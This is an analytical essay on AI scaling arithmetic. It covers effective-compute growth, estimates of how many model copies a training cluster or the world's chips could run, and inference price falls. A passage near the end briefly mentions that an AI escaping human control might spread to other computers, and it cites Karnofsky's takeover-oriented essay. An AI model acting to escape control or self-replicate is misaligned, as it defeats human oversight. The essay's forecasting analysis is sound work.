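Much of the improvement after pretraining comes from reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. According to Epoch AI's collection of estimates, a single technique of this kind usually improves performance as much as using 5 to 30 times as much training compute would. Early reasoning models gained about a factor of ten on some science and mathematics tests, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* calls this an advance comparable to the Transformer on at least some benchmarks.

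These figures are the sizes of individual improvements, not yearly rates. A tenfold gain over two years averages 3.2-fold a year, but growth continues at that rate only if developers find another tenfold gain in the next two years.

Anthropic has not published a calculation for its informal estimate of threefold a year. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) multiplied this estimate by 4.2-fold growth in compute and 2.8-fold progress in algorithms to get 35-fold a year. Under the same policy, Anthropic reassessed a model after a fourfold rise in effective compute or after six months of post-training improvements. It measured these improvements in months because it had no metric for their size.

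Whether to multiply by the extra factor of three depends on how researchers measured the algorithmic rate. The figure of 2.8 comes from pretraining loss, so it leaves out most post-training gains and overlaps little with the factor of three. The sixfold rate from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* comes from the benchmark scores of finished models, so it already includes some of the benefit of reasoning, and multiplying it by three would count that benefit twice.

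Compute can also be counted twice. Suppose a developer used 100 units of compute for pretraining last year, and this year adds 100 units of reinforcement learning to the same pretraining run. The new model is as good as one pretrained with 300 units would have been. Effective compute has tripled, because physical compute doubled and better methods contributed a factor of 1.5. If a forecaster compares the new model only with its pretraining run, post-training seems to be worth a factor of three. That factor already includes the added compute, so multiplying it by the doubling in physical compute gives a sixfold rise, twice the true one.

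A single factor for all improvements in training, such as Anson Ho's guess of tenfold, avoids both problems but has a very wide interval.

### Multiplying compute and algorithms

With the current fivefold growth in physical compute, MacAskill and Moorhouse's calculation gives 5 × 3 = 15 instead of 13.5. The table below shows the results for other rates of algorithmic progress and for physical compute growing only threefold a year, as it has for the largest known training run since GPT-4.

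| Algorithmic progress a year | Effective compute, with 5x physical growth | Orders of magnitude a year | Effective compute, with 3x physical growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x (close to the small-scale experiments) | 10x | 1.00 | 6x |
| 3x (the usual figure for pretraining) | 15x | 1.18 | 9x |
| 10x (Anson Ho's guess, including post-training) | 50x | 1.70 | 30x |

Tenfold yearly growth in effective compute is a cautious estimate if physical compute still grows fivefold a year. If physical compute growth has slowed to threefold, combining it with the usual rate of algorithmic progress gives slightly less than tenfold.

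If the errors in the two rates are independent, the combined error in orders of magnitude is the square root of the sum of their squares:

combined error = √(error in compute² + error in algorithms²)

Epoch AI's interval for yearly growth in physical compute, fourfold to sixfold, spans about 0.09 orders of magnitude either way. If the threefold rate for algorithms could be wrong by a factor of two, or 0.30 orders of magnitude, the combined error is √(0.09² + 0.30²) = 0.31, a factor of about 2.1. Effective compute would then grow between 7-fold and 31-fold a year. Knowing the growth in physical compute exactly would narrow this range only to between 7.5-fold and 30-fold, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from algorithms.

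Anson Ho's tenfold guess, with an interval of a factor of five either way, gives a product of 50-fold and a range of about 10-fold to 250-fold. Errors in a yearly rate also compound, so three years of growth at between 7-fold and 31-fold a year would multiply effective compute by between about 400 and 30,000.

### When the factors depend on each other

Multiplying the two rates assumes that developers would find the same algorithms, and gain as much from them, however fast compute grew. Gundlach and colleagues' results cast doubt on this. If a method helps more at larger scale, its benefit grows as training runs grow, even if nobody invents anything new.

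They illustrate the problem with a series of modern Transformers that share the same design but use increasing amounts of compute. The efficiency gain over LSTMs rises by 63% a year, while the gain over a simpler Transformer that uses all its parameters for every token stays at a factor of two, so progress by that measure is zero. Both measurements are correct. The 63% rate is what one would expect if the advantage over LSTMs grows with roughly the cube root of compute and compute grows about fourfold a year.

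The dependence of algorithmic progress on compute matters most when forecasting a slowdown in compute growth. Suppose physical compute grows fivefold a year and measured algorithmic progress is threefold, but part of that progress grows with the cube root of compute. Scaling up then contributes a factor of 1.7 and new methods contribute 1.75. If compute growth drops to twofold a year, the factor from scaling falls to 1.26 and algorithmic progress falls to 2.2-fold. Effective compute then grows 4.4-fold a year, whereas a forecaster who treated compute and algorithmic progress as independent would expect sixfold growth. After three years, the forecast would be about two and a half times the actual value.

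*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers a more extreme case. The usual model is capability = A × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. The alternative is:

capability = min(A, T) × T

In this model, algorithms help only as far as there is enough compute to use them. If algorithms (A) are at 50 and compute (T) is at 100, capability is 5,000. Raising A to 100 doubles capability, but raising A further does nothing until T increases. If enough good algorithms already exist, a tenfold increase in T would raise capability a hundredfold. A researcher using the usual model would attribute a factor of ten to algorithmic progress, even though that progress had happened earlier.

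The paper treats the evidence against the usual model as conclusive, but the experiments used models too small to settle the question. Another explanation the paper offers for that evidence is that developers may have found methods suited to large scale because they were planning to scale up. If compute stopped growing, they might look for and find methods that work better at a fixed size.

Discovering algorithms takes compute too, since researchers have to test their ideas. Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Conversely, an idea that seems useless in a small experiment may be valuable in a large one, and a laboratory without enough compute would never find out. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress itself. Anson Ho agrees that this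 is a serious constraint but thinks it may apply less to gains from better data.

Multiplying growth in compute by algorithmic progress describes the past more reliably than it forecasts a world where compute grows at a different rate. Developers were scaling up, so they got any algorithmic benefits that depended on scale, and effective compute rose accordingly. Gundlach and colleagues also found that most of the methods they tested help small and large models about equally. In the 2024 study, formulas that let the exponents change over time predicted held-out models about as well as the simple version, so those data do not settle whether algorithmic gains depend on scale. If compute keeps growing at its recent rate, multiplying the two factors is a reasonable approximation for a few years.

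### Comparing the product with measured capability

Benchmark scores allow a partial check. In the formula from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, total growth in effective compute depends only on k and how fast capability rises. An error in the estimate of physical compute therefore changes the split between compute and algorithms, but not their product. The scores of leading models rose by 0.55 units a year, which with k = 0.168 implies yearly growth of exp(0.55/0.168), or about 26-fold. Estimating k from a single generation of Llama models gives about 16-fold, 21-fold or 100-fold, depending on the generation.

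These figures are higher than the 15-fold product for pretraining, as expected, because they include some post-training gains. They make growth well below tenfold look unlikely for that period, but they are too sensitive to k to distinguish 15-fold from 50-fold.

Capability has since risen faster. Epoch AI reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has increased by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. If 6 points corresponded to tenfold growth in effective compute, 14 points would correspond to more than 200-fold growth. That seems too large to reflect training efficiency alone. Reasoning models also use far more compute to answer each question, and the index does not adjust for this.

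A single index also hides differences between kinds of task. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics but scored 164 on software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. A forecaster who converted these scores into effective compute would rank Astra higher using mathematics and lower using software engineering, even though each model had only one training history.

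## From a training run to a number of copies

An organisation that has just trained a model has enough chips to run many copies of it. Machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt explains in *What will GPT-2030 look like* (2023) that training runs many copies of the model in parallel, and the organisation still has the chips when training ends.

### Deriving the number of copies

Training a model with N active parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP. If the run lasts T seconds, the chips deliver an average of 6ND/T FLOP/s. Running the model takes about 2N FLOP per token, so the same chips can then produce tokens at this rate:

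(6ND / T) ÷ 2N = 3D / T tokens per second

In another period as long as the training run, the chips could therefore produce 3D tokens, three times as many as the model processed in training. If each copy produces r tokens a second, then:

**copies = 3D / (T × r)**

The number of copies depends on how much data the developer used, how long training took and how fast each copy works. The size of the model cancels out, because doubling it doubles both the compute needed per token and the number of chips needed to train it on the same data in the same time.

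Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, and generating a token with it takes 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP. The same compute used for training could therefore generate about 900 billion tokens, three times the roughly 300 billion it was trained on. Steinhardt estimates that humans think at 380 words, or about 500 tokens, a minute. At that speed, generating 900 billion tokens would take one copy about 3,400 years, or 3,400 copies one year.

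A result stated in copy-years doesn't depend on how long training took. A developer that spreads the same training run over 100 days instead of 50 needs half as many chips, so it can run half as many copies at once. The compute used for the training run is still enough for the same number of copy-years.

The formula assumes that chips run a model as efficiently as they train it, which is usually too optimistic. It also covers only pretraining. In reinforcement learning the model produces its own practice attempts, so total training compute C is greater than 6ND, and the same compute could produce C/(2N) tokens. A developer that adds chips for reinforcement learning without enlarging the model can run more copies afterwards.

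### Davidson's estimate for GPT-4

In the Future of Life Institute's *Tom Davidson on How Quickly AI Could Automate the Economy* (2023), a podcast interview, Davidson estimated that OpenAI could run about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 at once. Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, started from a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 115 days:

1. 115 days is about 10⁷ seconds, so the chips delivered about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.
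2. OpenAI had not published the size of GPT-4. Davidson assumed that it followed the Chinchilla rule, named after a 2022 model from DeepMind, under which the best use of a fixed training budget is about 20 tokens per parameter. Setting D = 20N in 6ND = 3 × 10²⁵ gives N = 5 × 10¹¹, or 500 billion parameters.
3. Each token then takes 10¹² FLOP, so the chips can produce 3 million tokens a second.
4. At 10 tokens a second for each copy, a generous allowance for one person's speech, writing and thought, that makes 300,000 copies.

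The number of copies does not depend much on the training estimate, because a smaller training run also implies a smaller model. With Epoch AI's later, smaller estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same steps give about 250,000 copies.

Davidson then assumed that GPT-5 would have ten times the parameters and ten times the training data, and that both would grow tenfold again for GPT-6. Each step multiplies training compute by 100 and compute per token by 10. If each training run takes the same time, the developer needs 100 times the computing power at each step and can run ten times as many copies. That gives 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6.

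OpenAI's training compute has grown more slowly than Davidson projected. In the projection, GPT-6 would use 10,000 times as much training compute as GPT-4, but GPT-6 Astra is estimated to have used only about 45 times as much. If Astra's training took 100 days and the model followed the Chinchilla rule, the chips used to train it could run about 1.9 million copies at 10 tokens a second each. This way of estimating the number of copies still works, but the GPT numbers in the projection were a poor guide to when each level of compute would be reached.

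In *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Davidson predicts that a laboratory will be able to multiply its workforce 100,000-fold once it trains an AI that can fully replace its employees. For a laboratory of 1,000 people, that means 100 million workers, about three times the projected number of GPT-6 copies.

### Karnofsky's several hundred million

Holden Karnofsky reached a much higher number in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022). He argued that whoever creates the first human-level AI could use the computing power it took to create it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That many copies would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

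In a footnote, Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ FLOP and that each copy needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Dividing the first by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years of work. He based both assumptions on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates the requirements of advanced AI partly by comparison with the human brain, and adjusted them for an AI that arrives relatively early, around 2036. His figure for running a copy is a tenth of the report's central estimate, and his figure for training is ten times the report's central estimate of the compute that would be available that year.

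Converting the estimates to copy-years makes them comparable:

| Estimate | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute per copy (FLOP/s) | Copies for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt, GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 3 × 10¹² | 3,400 |
| Davidson, GPT-4 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 10¹³ | 95,000 |
| Steinhardt, a model in 2030 | 10²⁸ | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | 1.8 million |
| Davidson, "GPT-6" | 3 × 10²⁹ | 10¹⁵ | 9.5 million |
| Karnofsky, human-level AI | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 300 million |

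Karnofsky's total is about 30 times Davidson's total for GPT-6, because he assumes a training run about three times as large and copies that each need a tenth as much compute. Davidson's figure for compute per copy rises as models grow, whereas Karnofsky sets his separately, using the brain as a guide. Steinhardt considers Karnofsky's estimate somewhat high and would expect about 18 million copies from a run of 10³⁰ FLOP.

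A run of that size would take about 1,000 times the compute estimated for GPT-6 Astra. Running 300 million copies at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each would take about 80 million H100s at 40% utilisation, more than the roughly 50 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers will have sold by the end of 2026. Astra's training compute would run about 300,000 copies for a year, using Karnofsky's figure for compute per copy.

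### What one tenfold year adds

Suppose effective compute grows tenfold in a year, split evenly between physical compute and algorithms, so that each contributes a factor of 3.2 (the square root of ten). Suppose too that the chips available for inference grow as fast as physical training compute. The growth in the number of copies then depends on how the compute needed to run each copy changes.

| Rule | Compute per copy after one year | Copies after one year | Copies after three years |
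|---|---|---|---|
| **Square root:** the frontier model grows with the square root of physical compute | 1.8x | 1.8x | 5.6x |
| **Flat cost:** a token from the frontier model takes the same compute as before | 1x | 3.2x | 32x |
| **Fixed ability:** ability stays the same and all algorithmic gains carry over to inference | 0.32x | 10x | 1,000x |

The square-root rule follows from Davidson's assumption. If developers increase parameters and data in equal proportion, 3.2 times the compute can train a model with 1.8 times as many parameters on 1.8 times as many tokens. The chips do 3.2 times as much arithmetic, but each copy needs 1.8 times as much, so the number of copies of the frontier model grows 1.8-fold. Algorithmic progress makes these copies more capable but does not increase their number.

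Under the flat-cost rule, the frontier population grows as fast as the hardware. Better algorithms improve the model and offset the extra compute that a more capable model would otherwise need.

A tenfold rise in effective compute yields ten times as many copies only under the fixed-ability rule. Under this rule, the developer forgoes any improvement in ability and uses all the algorithmic progress to run the model with less compute. Measured prices suggest that the rule can underestimate the growth in copies, since Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score.

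After three years, the fixed-ability rule gives almost 180 times as many copies as the square-root rule. The copies differ in ability between the two rules, so the results are not competing forecasts of the same number.

Physical compute has recently grown faster than an even split between physical compute and algorithms would imply, and the total capacity of inference chips has grown more slowly than the compute used in training runs. The next table assumes that physical training compute grows fivefold a year and that algorithms add a twofold gain, so effective compute still grows tenfold.

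| Rule | Inference chips grow 5x | Inference chips grow 4x (OpenAI, 2023–2025) | Inference chips grow 2.6x (worldwide, year to mid-2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | 2.2x | 1.8x | 1.2x |
| Flat cost | 5x | 4x | 2.6x |
| Fixed ability | 10x | 8x | 5.2x |

The lowest result, 1.2-fold, applies if everyone runs the newest models and those models grow faster than the chip supply can comfortably support. Effective compute for training would still have risen tenfold in that case.

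### Aschenbrenner's argument for flat costs

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner supports the flat-cost rule with a calculation and with prices. He reasons that under the Chinchilla rule, model size grows with the square root of effective training compute, so a tenfold rise would make the model 3.2 times as large and 3.2 times as expensive to run. But about half of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude, comes from algorithms. If this 3.2-fold algorithmic gain also applies to inference, it cancels the increase in running cost.

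Whether it does depends on what the better algorithms save. Some let a developer reach the same result with fewer parameters, and others let it use less data. Under the Chinchilla rule, *effective* parameters and *effective* data should each grow 3.2-fold in a tenfold year. The number of actual parameters then depends on where the algorithmic gain falls:

- If the whole gain reduces the parameters needed, the model stays the same size and the number of copies grows 3.2-fold.
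- If the gain is split evenly, the model grows 1.8-fold and so does the number of copies, as under the square-root rule.
- If the whole gain reduces the data needed, the model grows 3.2-fold and the number of copies does not grow at all.

Aschenbrenner's argument therefore depends on nearly all the progress coming from more efficient use of parameters. The preferred fit in Ho and colleagues' 2024 study attributed nearly all of it to more efficient use of data, though they could not reliably separate the two. Techniques that reduce only the cost of inference could still keep the cost per token flat. Aschenbrenner counts on some of these and presents the rule only as a rough approximation.

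Prices fit the rule better. Aschenbrenner notes that in 2024 GPT-4 cost less to use than GPT-3 had at its release. Similarly, the investment firm a16z notes that OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, cost $60 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-3 at launch.

Compute per token may have changed even though the price stayed flat. If price-performance improved by 30% to 49% a year, a dollar bought three to five times as much computing power when o1 came out, about four years after GPT-3. OpenAI could have used several times the compute per token at the same price, or it could have changed its profit margin.

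If the price per token stays constant in dollars, the number of copies grows with spending, not with computing power. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold in a year, split evenly between hardware and algorithms, so that hardware grows 3.2-fold. With price-performance improving 1.49-fold, spending would grow only 2.1-fold. The number of copies would grow by the same factor, which is close to the result of the square-root rule.

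### More data for each parameter

Developers now train models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. A smaller model trained for longer takes more compute to train than a Chinchilla-optimal model of the same ability, but less compute each time someone uses it. For a company with hundreds of millions of users, the compute saved can easily exceed the extra compute spent on training.

For a training run of a given size and length, the number of copies grows with the square root of the number of tokens per parameter. GPT-6 Astra's training run used an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the run lasted 100 days and used 20 tokens per parameter, the model would have 2.8 trillion active parameters and the chips could run 1.9 million copies. At 120 tokens per parameter, the model would have 1.1 trillion active parameters and the chips could run 4.8 million copies. OpenAI has not disclosed the real ratio,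 so these figures only illustrate how much the number of copies depends on it.

A higher ratio raises the number of copies once. The growth rate rises only while developers keep increasing the ratio, and a shortage of data could force them to lower it. In the formula 3D/(T × r), the number of copies cannot grow if D stops growing, even if the developer builds a much larger cluster. The larger cluster would train a bigger model, and the extra compute needed to run each copy would use up all the extra chips.

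D counts every token processed, including repeated ones, so a developer can postpone this limit by training on the same text several times or by generating new text. In his forecast for 2030, Steinhardt used the Chinchilla scaling rule to estimate that one training run's compute could produce 2.5 million years of human-speed work. He lowered this to 1.8 million, with a middle range of 400,000 to 10 million, because developers might run short of natural text.

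### Sparse models

The derivation still holds for sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, if N stands for active parameters in both training and inference. Using the total parameter count instead would give far too few copies. Davidson's figure assumes 500 billion active parameters for GPT-4. If the model used only 250 billion, the same chips could run 600,000 copies.

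Sparse designs also weaken the link between a model's ability and the compute needed to run it. Developers can add parameters to store more knowledge without using more parameters per token. This supports the flat-cost rule for as long as developers can keep making models sparser. The chips must still hold all the parameters in memory, so an estimate of the number of copies based only on arithmetic can be too high.

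### Smaller training runs for better models

The newest model does not always come from the largest training run. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training. New post-training methods let OpenAI outperform GPT-4.5 with less training compute, but they were probably not ready to use at GPT-4.5's scale.

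Counting copies from a training run works best when the run occupies most of a developer's chips. OpenAI used most of its research compute in 2024 for other work, and for a laboratory like that, the method gives a minimum. Estimating OpenAI's chips from GPT-5's training run, for example, would have given a smaller number than before, even though the company had many more chips.

### Reasoning uses up the copies

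Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, which changes how much work a cluster does with the same number of tokens. If a new model needs ten times as many tokens for the same task, it takes ten copies running at the old speed to do the work one did before. Under the flat-cost rule, a 3.2-fold yearly rise in tokens per task would cancel all the growth in hardware.

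The extra tokens usually improve answers, so a developer can use them to reach a level of ability earlier than it could through training alone. It may then be able to run only a few copies at that level at first. Suppose that using 1,000 times as many tokens for each task makes up for training with 100 times less compute, and that the developer's cluster is a hundredth of the size. Under the square-root rule, its model takes a tenth of the compute per token, so each task takes 100 times as much compute. The cluster can therefore do only one ten-thousandth as many tasks. The developer would have the equivalent of 3,000 copies, instead of the 30 million in Davidson's projection for GPT-6.

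The number could rise quickly from there, because the developer would have strong reasons to shorten the model's reasoning or to train a larger model that needs less of it. But a forecast that the first human-level model could run as millions of copies assumes that the model reaches human level without unusually long reasoning.

### One cluster, five answers

The methods for estimating compute per copy give very different answers for the same hardware. A future training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be about 200 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. If the run lasted 100 days, the cluster would deliver 2.3 × 10²² FLOP/s.

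| Assumption about the model | Copies |
|---|---|
| Compute per token grows in proportion to training compute, starting from GPT-3 | 10,000 |
| A copy needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the central estimate in Cotra's report | 23 million |
| Model size follows the Chinchilla rule | 28 million |
| A copy needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, as Karnofsky assumes | 230 million |
| Compute per token stays at Davidson's estimate for GPT-4 | 2.3 billion |

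The results that depend on tokens assume 10 tokens a second for each copy. They differ by a factor of more than 200,000, but the extremes are the least believable. The lowest comes from assuming that a developer trains an enormous model on only 300 billion tokens, the amount used for GPT-3. No developer would do that, because a smaller model trained on more data would be better and take less compute to run. The highest comes from assuming that compute per token stays the same while training compute grows almost 7,000-fold. Sparse designs and better algorithms could limit the increase in compute per token, but there is little evidence that it would stay flat for so long.

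The three middle rows give between 23 million and 230 million copies. The brain-based figure of 23 million and the Chinchilla figure of 28 million are close by coincidence. At this scale, a Chinchilla-style model needs about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per copy, which is near Cotra's central estimate for the brain. With a training run 100 times smaller, the Chinchilla method would give ten times fewer copies and the brain method 100 times fewer.

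### From the training cluster to the world's chips

If an AI could do any job a person can do remotely, its developer could turn computing power directly into revenue. The developer could then outbid almost every other customer for rented chips and use the profits to rent more. If two companies had such an AI, they would bid against each other, but whichever won would use the chips to run human-level AI. On this argument, the relevant number of copies is how many could run on most of the world's chips.

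If GPT-6 Astra's training took 100 days at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, it used the equivalent of about 270,000 H100s. The chips sold worldwide by the end of 2026 will amount to roughly 180 times as many H100 equivalents. Under the Chinchilla rule, the training chips could run 1.9 million copies of the model, and all the chips sold could run about 350 million if they were all in operation and suitable for it.

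Karnofsky also expects human-level AIs to earn money that pays for hardware beyond the training cluster, which could quickly bring their number to billions. Steinhardt more cautiously suggests that a developer with strong reasons could perhaps run ten times as many copies as its training chips allow. He estimates that GPT-4's training used only about 0.01% of the world's computing resources but expects later runs to use a larger share, which would leave less room to expand.

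Contracts and customers, as well as chips, limit how quickly a developer could run more copies. Cloud providers have promised much of their capacity to others, sometimes for years. Employers would need time to decide which work to hand over, and the developer would need their payments, or investors' money, to outbid everyone else for computing capacity. A government might also confine the model to secure data centres to prevent theft. For months, these obstacles could keep the number of copies close to what the developer's own chips can support, and perhaps for longer if governments intervened.

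Theft or a leak of the model's parameters would remove most of these limits. Anyone with the parameters and enough suitable chips could run the model without the developer's permission, and several groups could start at once. An AI that escaped human control might also try to spread to other computers. In either case, the number of chips the developer owns would no longer limit the number of copies.

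## How fast the number of copies grows at a fixed level of ability

At a fixed level of ability, the number of AI copies that the world's chips can run is probably growing about sevenfold or eightfold a year. The best-known estimate is much higher. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the compute available for inference grows about 2.5-fold a year and that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year. Multiplied together, these rates mean the "AI population" could grow 25-fold a year, or 75-fold if post-training gains add another factor of three.

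The tenfold fall comes mainly from prices. Prices fall partly because chips get cheaper, which the 2.5-fold growth in compute already includes, and partly because competition reduces profit margins, which does not let a chip run any more copies.

### Where the 25-fold figure comes from

MacAskill and Moorhouse reach the figure of 2.5 in two rough ways. The first uses the computing power of Nvidia's deployed chips, which had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. Inference compute grows at the same rate if developers keep the same split of chips between training and inference. The second multiplies the revenue growth of major AI companies, which was two- to threefold a year, by the growth in computing power a dollar buys, which was about 1.35-fold a year. The lower revenue figure gives 2 × 1.35 = 2.7. The world's stock of AI computing power grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, close to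 their estimate.

The tenfold yearly fall in cost is based on one comparison. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for GPT-3.5, which scored 65% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. By early 2025, customers could use Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 73%, for about $0.04 per million. That is a 500-fold fall in about 2.3 years, or 15-fold a year, so "around 10x" is a cautious summary. Most of the fall came before September 2024, when the price was already about $0.065. This implies a fall of about 24-fold a year up to that point and only 2.6-fold a year afterwards.

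The 75-fold figure is harder to defend. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B had both gone through post-training, so the fall in price already includes whatever post-training contributed.

### From training compute to running cost

MacAskill and Moorhouse also offer a theoretical argument based on pretraining. They write that doubling effective training compute very roughly halves the cost of running a model at a given level of ability. Effective training compute grows about tenfold a year, so the running cost should fall about tenfold a year.

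A footnote cites two results, and only the first supports the claim. Andy Jones found in 2021 that, in a simple board game, ten times as much compute in training could replace about 15 times as much compute during play, which is more than the claim requires. The second result, for language models, is the Chinchilla rule, which keeps parameters and training data in proportion. If a better method reaches the same ability with half the parameters, it also needs half the data, so it takes a quarter of the training compute. Halving the compute needed to run each copy therefore requires a fourfold gain in effective training compute rather than a twofold one. A tenfold gain would cut the compute per copy by a factor of only √10, or about 3.2, and the AI population would grow about eightfold a year instead of 25-fold.

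Even 3.2-fold may be too high, because more than half of the growth in effective training compute comes from larger training runs. A larger run reduces the compute needed to run a model of a given ability only if the developer trains a smaller model on more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends. This saving quickly runs out under the scaling law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Suppose both exponents are 0.3. At the Chinchilla optimum, the error from too few parameters then equals the error from too little data. Halving the parameters multiplies the first error by 2^0.3, or 1.23. To keep the loss unchanged, the second error has to fall to 0.77 times its old value, which takes 2.4 times as much data. Training compute is proportional to parameters times data, so it rises by 20%.

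| Model size | Data for the same loss | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla optimum | 1x | 1x |
| Half | 2.4x | 1.2x |
| A quarter | 11x | 2.8x |
| An eighth | about 800x | about 100x |

The first halving of the model's size takes little training compute, but the third takes about 36 times as much as the second. Below about a tenth of the original size, no amount of data is enough to keep its ability the same. Research that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite similarly suggests that each technique for trading training compute against inference compute cuts one by about a factor of ten but raises the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten.

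Once developers have taken this saving, only better algorithms can keep lowering the compute needed for a fixed ability. If algorithmic progress cuts training compute threefold a year, the usual estimate, the Chinchilla rule implies that the compute needed to run a model of fixed ability falls by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, a year. Techniques that reduce only inference compute would add to this by an amount that can't be calculated from the rule, so the overall rate has to come from measurements.

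### The price of reaching the same score

The range of 9-fold to 900-fold a year in the previous section comes from *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Adamczewski, 2025). The study measured how quickly the price of matching leading models' earlier scores on six benchmarks fell. Epoch AI found that the price of GPT-4's performance on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The fastest falls were all recent, so Epoch AI was unsure whether they would last.

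That study compared prices per token, which exaggerate the saving if newer models use more tokens for each answer. *The Price of Progress* avoids this problem by estimating the cost of running an entire benchmark. The researchers collected archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens that each model used. They then fitted this equation:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ · score + β₂ · t

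Here t is time in years, and the score is on a scale that accounts for its 100% limit. β₂ is the yearly change in the natural logarithm of the price at a constant score, so a value of −1.6 means the price falls by a factor of e^1.6, or about five, each year. The main results use only models that offered a better score or a lower price than any earlier model.

| Benchmark | Yearly price fall, all models (90% interval) | Open-weight models only | Open-weight, after removing cheaper chips (90% interval) |
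|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5.3x (2.4–11.5) | 4.6x | 3.2x (1.5–6.8) |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7x (5.3–25.9) | 4.7x | 3.3x (1.4–7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 4.7x (0.7–32) | too few models | – |

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so companies that offer one cannot charge much more than the cost of the chips. The researchers therefore attribute the gap between the first two columns of results mostly to competition. That gap is a factor of about 1.15 a year for science and about 2.5 for mathematics. To get the last column, they divide by 1.43 a year to account for cheaper hardware. Epoch AI's newer rate of 1.49 would give almost the same answer, about 3.1 for both benchmarks.

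The remaining factor of three is the study's estimate of algorithmic progress in inference for users who always switch to the best-value model. When the researchers included every open-weight model, the gain after adjusting for cheaper chips was only 1.9-fold a year for mathematics and disappeared for science. The rate also depends on the level of ability. For science questions, before any adjustment for hardware, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest range fell 1.7-fold.

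*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a later Epoch AI report, finds faster price falls. It measures the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023, the price has fallen about 47% a quarter. At that rate, 8% of the price remains after a year, a fall of about 13-fold. The report's summary, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), gives rates of 7-fold to 10-fold a year for games and 16-fold to 19-fold for mathematics.

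In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for $0.0004 a question. This 725-fold fall works out to more than 80-fold a year, far above the average, because it came soon after models first reached that score. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a newly reached score falls about 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies may charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up.

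Prices across the whole market have fallen much more slowly. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) combined benchmark scores with about 21,000 posted prices for 3,208 models into a quality-adjusted price index. The index fell about 2.1-fold a year (0.73 log points) over 2025 and 2026. Part of the difference from the 13-fold figure is probably that Zhu's index covers models in general, while Roodman looks for the cheapest model at each score.

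Zhu's result also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Test questions sometimes end up in a model's training data, which inflates its scores. Removing the benchmarks that showed signs of this left the ranking of models almost unchanged but moved the index by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of 1.6. If developers tune cheap models to well-known tests, the price of a given score will fall faster than the price of work of a given quality.

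### Counting cheaper chips twice

The price of a task has three parts:

**price per task = compute per task × cost of a unit of compute × markup**

The markup is the ratio of the price to the cost of the compute. Only the compute per task affects how many copies a given set of chips can run. If the cost of chips falls by a factor of 1.43, the price falls too, but each chip still runs the same number of copies. The lower cost lets a company buy more chips, but those extra chips are already included in the growth in inference compute.

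There are two consistent ways to calculate the growth in copies. One multiplies the growth in physical compute by the fall in compute per task. If inference compute grows 2.5-fold and compute per task falls 3.2-fold, the open-weight estimate for science, the number of copies grows 2.5 × 3.2 = 8.0-fold. The other assumes a constant markup and multiplies the growth in spending by the fall in the price per task. If inference compute grows 2.5-fold and chips get 1.43 times as cheap, spending grows 1.75-fold. With a 4.6-fold fall in the price per task, the number of copies again grows 8.0-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse combine the compute growth from the first method with the price fall from the second, so they count cheaper chips twice.

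That error alone has a modest effect. Dividing their tenfold fall by 1.43 leaves a 7.0-fold fall, and the AI population would still grow 17.5-fold a year. Most of the difference between 25-fold and 8-fold growth comes from profit margins and the slower price falls in later data.

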